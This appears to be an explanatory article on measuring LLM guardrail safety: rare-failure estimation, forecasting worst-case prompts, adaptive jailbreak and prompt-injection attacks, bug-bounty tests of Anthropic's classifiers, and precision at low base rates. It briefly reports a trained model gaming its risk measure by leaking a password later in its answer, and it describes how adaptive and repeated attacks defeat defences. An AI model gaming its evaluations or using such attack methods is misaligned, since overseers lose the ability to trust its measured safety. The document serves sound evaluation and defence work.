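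$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 versions of each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The divisor is then 3.4, so the prompts are worth about 880 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 290, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent prompts would give. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

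The second assumption is harder to satisfy because nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to sample from. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most real queries are harmless, so this difference is unsurprising and doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur considers a large public collection of real attacks a higher priority than bigger benchmarks.

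A test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless its prompts are a representative sample. A guardrail could block 3,000 harmful prompts in standard Mandarin and still miss almost half of the harmful prompts in Taiwanese slang. People who revise their requests after each refusal also search for cases that a random sample would rarely include.

### One answer per prompt

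Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a verdict based on one answer matched the majority verdict from 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts.

A model that usually responds safely to a harmful request may still give a harmful answer to a user who asks many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

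Evaluators therefore need to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. That implies a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts, but readers can't work out what share of the answers were harmful.

### Estimating a rare failure for a known prompt

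Sampling is expensive when a prompt produces a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a method for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

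$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the model being tested to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

The method also showed how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safeguards. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than 1 in a million for the original wording, but 19% for one of the rephrased versions. A test with a single wording of each request could therefore miss a failure that ordinary users would soon find.

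*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a related method for models with extra safety training. One model was trained to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. A test of 2,000 attempts typically found no failures in either the original model or the trained one. By the rule of three, both failure rates could have been as high as 0.15%, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped.

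ALE measures how training changed the model's word probabilities and reverses that change, going past the original model until failures become common. It then measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate changes as the reversal gets stronger, and extrapolates from these to the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

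Both methods require access to the model's internals or its full word probabilities, so they suit developers and testers of open models better than outside testers of commercial ones. Their estimates can also be wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling was sometimes far off on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms, while their extrapolation was more reliable. Both methods' estimates apply only to the prompts the evaluator chose.

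### Forecasting the worst prompt nobody has tested

To say something about untested prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that an answer to it will show the harmful behaviour. A prompt can have a probability above zero even if no harmful answer appeared in testing. They then convert each probability to a score:

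$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then near the top

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest prompt among $n$, they find the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, by setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$:

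$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The last step is to convert this score back to a probability.

For an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1%. A line through those two points gives:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
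| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The worst prompt in the test would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, but the worst of a million prompts would do so about once in four tries.

The same line can forecast how often prompts will exceed some level of risk, or the chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts. That chance can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

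Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. To save money, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. A smaller test with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

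A tenfold error may be acceptable if the forecast is one in a billion, but not if it is 5%. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, and ten prompts are few to base any forecast on.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their more general estimates of harm. They put 30% of their rephrased requests in the test and used them to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could be in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict the effect of new kinds of request.

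### When the test leaves out a kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts were much worse on prompts from real users. They took WildChat prompts with a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

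One possible cause is a rare kind of prompt that is riskier than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which users try to get a model to reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 random prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment with 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the attacks.

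A larger mismatch makes the problem worse. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The choice of prompts also affects methods that need no access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts.

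Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer.

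Evaluators who can't retrain the model can use the rule of three to estimate roughly how large a random sample they need. To have a 95% chance of including at least one prompt of a kind that makes up 0.32% of the total, they would need about 935 prompts. If they already suspect that such prompts exist, writing some and testing them as a separate category takes much less work.

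## Attackers who adapt

A guardrail's results on a random sample of prompts are a poor guide to how well it will perform against attackers, who look for the prompts it handles worst and keep trying after a refusal.

### What a fixed list of attacks measures

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 published attacks on ten models. Against one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average. Half of them never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. The model seems robust against an attacker who picks one of the 30 at random, but an attacker who tries several and keeps the best would do about nine times as well.

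A fixed list also leaves out attacks that someone might write for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such evaluations typically reuse prompts that worked on earlier models, or run automated attacks without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence. Their automated attacks tried a prompt, scored the result and used the score to write the next prompt. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

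One of the 12 defences was spotlighting, which marks off retrieved text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A contest with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on it.

The gap is smaller in some newer tests but still large. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guardrail that stopped nearly every instance of a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% for defences that did well against fixed attacks. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the paper used 420 cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, all from a subset it calls vulnerable. The small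 sample also makes the 50% figure uncertain. With 20 successes in 40 cases, the true rate could be from about 34% to 66%.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence isn't really secure if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. This is the usual standard in computer security, but it is strict for a guardrail. A guardrail that takes weeks to defeat may give an operator a lot of protection if most attackers give up or get caught first. To judge that, an evaluator has to measure how many attempts or hours an attack takes.

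### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can succeed by persisting. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
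|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a guardrail cuts an attacker's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a weak obstacle when a program can make them. In the invented service, guardrail A misses 1% of harmful requests and guardrail B misses 10%. If one person sent all 100 of the day's harmful requests to get a single answer, they would get it on about 63% of days with A and almost every day with B.

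Real attempts are seldom independent. Some goals are easy for an attacker and others nearly impossible, so a run of failures suggests that the next attempt will fail too. Suppose an attack works every time on one goal in 100 and never on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after 100 attempts at each goal. If goal $i$ has a success probability of $p_i$ per attempt, the expected share of $n$ goals that an attacker reaches within $k$ independent attempts at each one is

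$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This can never be higher than the figure from putting the average $p$ into the simple formula, and it is often much lower. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used strong prompt injections:

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
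|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The simple formula is nearly right for ten attempts but far off for 100. When the first ten attempts all failed, at least one of the next 90 succeeded in only about 44% of cases.

Learning from failure has the opposite effect. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 83%, compared with 39% if the chance stays at 1%. An evaluator can't calculate either effect from a single-attempt rate, so a test has to include repeated attempts.

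The success rate also depends on where the attack takes place. VentureBeat reports that one prompt injection attack never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

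### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test estimates its probability accurately. In practice, the tests need the same threat model, the same success criterion and the same number of tries.

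Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The study's researchers sampled 392 answers to each harmful request for the new method and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but they sampled only one answer for the older method. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed about 98% of the time in 392 tries, so the new method could have scored higher without being any better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the standard one.

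They then tested repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes answers more random. With 50 answers per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims a better attack should first show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

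A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Two tests that use different sets of harmful requests may therefore measure different things. The 160 requests are a poor set for measuring safety because many are harmless. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the set on the first try, without a jailbreak. Ten of the requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation. Comparing kinds of harm is also difficult, because requests about one subject may simply be easier to get past a guardrail than requests about another.

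The criterion for success matters because a judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different mistakes. On system A, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On system B, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so B looks much less safe although the two are equal. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In another study that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave success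 rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

An evaluator who knows both error rates for a system can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The correction works badly for a very robust guardrail. If 0.1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failed ones as successes, more than nine in ten recorded successes are mistakes. A person then has to check each recorded success, as Nasr and colleagues did with their attacks.

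People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack, and counting attempts can't settle the disagreement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

Buyers have little published data for comparing how well companies' models resist prompt injection. In a comparison of the companies' safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of environment, with some results given for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score from an internal test with known attacks, and Google published no such result for its Gemini 3 models. A lower number from one company could easily reflect fewer attempts or older attacks.

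### Measuring effort

Some evaluators measure how much work a successful attack takes. They may report the hours until the first successful attack, the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, or how many different questions a single method can get the model to answer.

The hours needed for a successful attack are easy to understand but hard to measure. Testers usually report their own hours, and a skilled tester may need far fewer than a beginner. The average for successful attacks leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it can be low even when most attackers would fail. The shortest time to a successful attack tends to fall as more people take part. The number of successes per thousand queries adjusts for the amount of testing, but it counts a careless query the same as one that took a week to plan.

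A jailbreak's breadth matters most for harms that take many steps. A universal jailbreak reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject, which in effect removes the safeguards. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers at every stage and can't tell when one is wrong. If that person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because a method that works on one will probably work on the next. Anthropic includes breadth in its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, along with how easily an attacker could discover the method.

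### The 2025 tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic used these measures on its Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from a written constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

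About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five in full detail. Testers produced many of the best-scoring reports by exploiting weaknesses in the automated grading, so the number of answered questions probably overstates how much dangerous help they got.

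The thousands of hours of human attacks are strong evidence about the prototype guardrail, but nobody could have deployed it, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's website. An improved version, trained on chemical weapons alone, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The paper reports automated attacks on that version, but no contest among human attackers.

Sharma and colleagues also excluded one report that seemed to be universal. A programming error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier flagged a response. Excluding the report makes sense for judging the classifier, but a test of the whole system should count it, because a real attacker would have used the error.

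In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A test that stopped on the fifth day would have found no universal jailbreak. Willison similarly notes, about a different system, that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

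The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and repaired weaknesses. But a determined group could spend far longer than a week on a real attack.

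### The two-stage successor

Cunningham and colleagues later compared an implementation of the older design with three newer ones. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack method got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
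|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier, which reads the response alongside the prompt, was more robust but cost more to run. A two-stage design saves money by using it only on exchanges that the first stage flags as suspicious. If the first stage wrongly flags an exchange, the second check uses a little more computing time but no user is refused as a result of the first flag alone, so the operator can set the first stage's threshold low.

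In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, a separate classifier produces its own score $z_{\text{classifier}}$, and the system combines it with the probe's score $z_{\text{probe}}$:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Out of 10,000 queries, the probe escalates about 550 and the system refuses about 5. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed collection of past attacks, pairing the probe with one classifier let fewer attacks through than pairing two classifiers.

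Any such design is vulnerable at the first stage, because a harmful exchange that gets past it never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates a share $r_1$ of harmful exchanges and the system blocks a share $r_2$ of those, the overall block rate is $r_1 \times r_2$. With invented values of 98% and 95%, it would be about 93%. An attacker who gets past the first-stage probe doesn't need to defeat the second-stage classifier, so evaluators have to attack the complete system.

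Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No method got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system had allowed this, after an average of 27 hours.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older one, chance would still put it at least this far ahead about 15% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the figure is about 25%. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If each query were independent, a gap that large in their favour would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But testers send many similar queries, so the true uncertainty is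 larger.

The conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set out also hold only in part. The criterion for a high-risk vulnerability stayed the same, but Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the two-stage systems. It also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal methods and less for narrow ones, and gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria. The systems protected different models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine a system's robustness.

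Testers of the two-stage systems also got access that didn't use up credits. If that led them to send more queries with less thought behind each one, the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries would fall even if the guardrail were just as weak.

The pool of testers also limits what a bounty program can show. For the first two-stage system, nobody in the program found a method that got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Experts could find them for the final system too, and 1,736 hours of bounty work can't rule that out.

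The reported reduction in refusals also needs careful reading, because the two rates were measured differently. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for the final system with 0.38% for the earlier generation. The 0.05% is the rate at which the final system flagged real traffic during a month when it ran without acting on its decisions. The 0.38% comes from the version that Sharma and colleagues trained on chemical weapons. It is the increase in refusals over the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals and wasn't statistically significant. The closest comparison is with the older system in the table above, which refused 0.073%. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, not almost nine tenths, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its clearest advantage is that it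 needs only about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation.

### Adaptive testing in 2026

Fable 5.1's classifiers get a perfect score on Anthropic's fixed test of harmful cyber requests, so the test can no longer distinguish a good guardrail from a better one. Anthropic also uses an automated attacker, a language model that can call the guarded model up to 400 times per task. The attacker is told when the guardrail blocks it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, which avoids some of the problems with judges. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on this test. The 400-call limit keeps the number of tries equal for every model, but a real attacker could make many more.

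Outside testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did produce one, but a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic says its policy allows every request made to Fable 5.1 in those sessions, and it expects weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Whether these sessions count as guardrail failures depends on the threat model. If each request were judged separately, none would count as a failure. Testing what an attacker can achieve with every available tool would require comparing the results with and without Fable 5.1.

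Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. By the rule of three, it could still succeed on up to 3% of similar harmful questions. The testing was also short, at 74 hours, compared with the earlier classifier tests. If serious vulnerabilities turned up once every 1,736 hours, a 74-hour test would find one only about 4% of the time.

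## From test scores to real traffic

Attacks make up a tiny share of the requests most guardrails receive, so even a guardrail with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. One that does very well on a test set can therefore be wrong about almost everything it blocks in real use.

### Precision and the base rate

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the block rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ requests, the guardrail correctly stops $\pi r N$ and wrongly stops $(1-\pi) f N$. Precision is the correct share of everything it stops:

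$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Each day, the hypothetical service's guardrail blocks 99 harmful requests, misses 1 and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 99/10,098, or 0.98%, which means that about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless.

Suppose an evaluator tests the same guardrail, at the same threshold, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The guardrail stops 990 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 99%.

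Dividing correct blocks by wrongful ones shows where the difference comes from:

$$\frac{\text{correct blocks}}{\text{wrongful blocks}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The ratio $r/f$ is 99 in both cases. The other factor depends only on the traffic, and it is 1 for the balanced test and 1/9,999 for the service.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
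| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.98% |

When harmful requests are this rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. Blocking every harmful request would raise precision from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly the same as the base rate.

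Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, do the same calculation for fraudulent video and voice calls. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate calls alone has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. The area under the ROC curve is the same in both cases. Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, they recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible values.

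### Why balanced test sets flatter a guardrail

Evaluators would have to go through about 30 million randomly sampled requests from the invented service's traffic to find 3,000 harmful ones. It therefore makes sense to measure the block rate on a test set with many harmful cases collected for the purpose. But precision, accuracy and F1 calculated from that set may not hold for real traffic, because they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases, which the evaluator chose.

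A guardrail can be much less precise on real traffic than on a test set. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested a Polish guardrail on 520 toxic prompts, 97% of them about crime, and the smaller of the guardrail's two current models had a precision of 98.5%. On 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users, the same model's precision was 77.7%. Rival guardrails did far worse, at 8% to 32%, although annotators judged each one by its own definition of unsafe content. The 77.7% comes from only 85 flagged prompts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 85%.

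The two sets also gave opposite results for an update to the guardrail. An earlier version had overreacted to crime, so the developers adjusted its threshold. On the toxic prompts, the block rate then fell from 70% to 56% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. On real prompts, wrongful flags fell by almost half, from 1.2% of prompts to 0.63%. Someone who saw only the toxic-prompt results would probably have rejected the update, but the real-prompt results alone wouldn't have shown that the guardrail had started missing many more requests about crime.

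Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found a worse problem with the same toxic prompts. A program that labels every prompt as crime scores 0.91 on their main test split when F1 is pooled across all categories. When they tuned their own classifier's thresholds on these prompts, it flagged every safe text as crime. Tuning on data that included safe text fixed this, but the classifier then caught fewer of the toxic prompts.

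Even a test set that is only 20% harmful can overstate a guardrail's precision on real traffic. *TWGuard* reports a precision of 99.2% on such a set. In the chatbot logs that supplied part of its data, annotators found 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 unique ones, or 0.23%. The true share may be higher, because they read only the 930 prompts that automated screening had picked out. At a base rate of 0.23%, the guardrail's reported error rates imply a precision of about 52%. But its false-positive rate is based on a single mistake in 532 harmless test cases. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would lower precision to about 17%.

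Capping the false-positive rate makes comparisons fairer, but the cap has to suit the traffic. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), two models had almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%, but when each model's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, one caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the other 46.6%. At the hypothetical service, however, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 50,000 safe requests blocked a day, and even the better model's precision would be below 0.2%.

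### How rare the relevant conversations are

An operator who wants to use the precision formula needs a base rate, and companies publish few of them. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
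| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Rare cases can still involve many people. Based on roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million might show suicidal tendencies.

Precision also depends on whether a guardrail judges messages or users. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with them. A guardrail with the invented service's error rates would have a precision of about 1% if it judged single messages for these signs, and about 6.5% if it judged each user's whole week. The suicide figures are harder to compare, because the one for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages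 also includes implicit signs.

These are also estimates of distress, which calls for a careful answer more often than a block. They don't show how many people ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change significantly as its methods improve. Its follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes cases that need extra caution as "much rarer" than safe interactions but gives no new percentage.

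Anthropic has published newer figures on a different problem, conversation patterns that could distort users' beliefs or actions. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* (Orland, 2026) reports on the company's study, which looked for these patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Briefly, quoting the article, says that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations had at least a "mild" potential for such distortion, depending on the type, and that the worst outcomes were much rarer. At those rates, the invented guardrail's precision would be 59% to 67%. A single service can therefore need a separate base rate for each kind of harm and level of severity.

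### Measuring false positives on live traffic

The most direct way to measure a false-positive rate is shadow deployment, in which the operator runs a new filter on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The share of requests it flags is

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

The first term can't be larger than the base rate, so when harmful requests are very rare, the flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The operator can then estimate the false-positive rate from the flag rate, without labelling anything. The invented guardrail, for example, flags 1.01% of traffic and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system is a flag rate of this kind.

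Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of traffic. In the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled to test the earlier system, a 0.05% rate would have produced only two or three flags. Shadow deployment also can't show how people would have reacted to a refusal, such as by rephrasing the request or giving up.

Reviewers can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the flags. If 3 of 300 are correct, precision is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. This sample doesn't measure how many harmful requests the guardrail missed. The invented guardrail misses one harmful request a day and allows 989,901 harmless ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of that day's allowed requests would have about a 1% chance of finding the miss. Wróbel and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their annotators read only prompts that at least one guardrail had flagged, so they could report precision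 but not a block rate.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so they have to use public logs such as WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The public logs were good enough for choosing a rough threshold, but not for predicting which system would refuse more real conversations.

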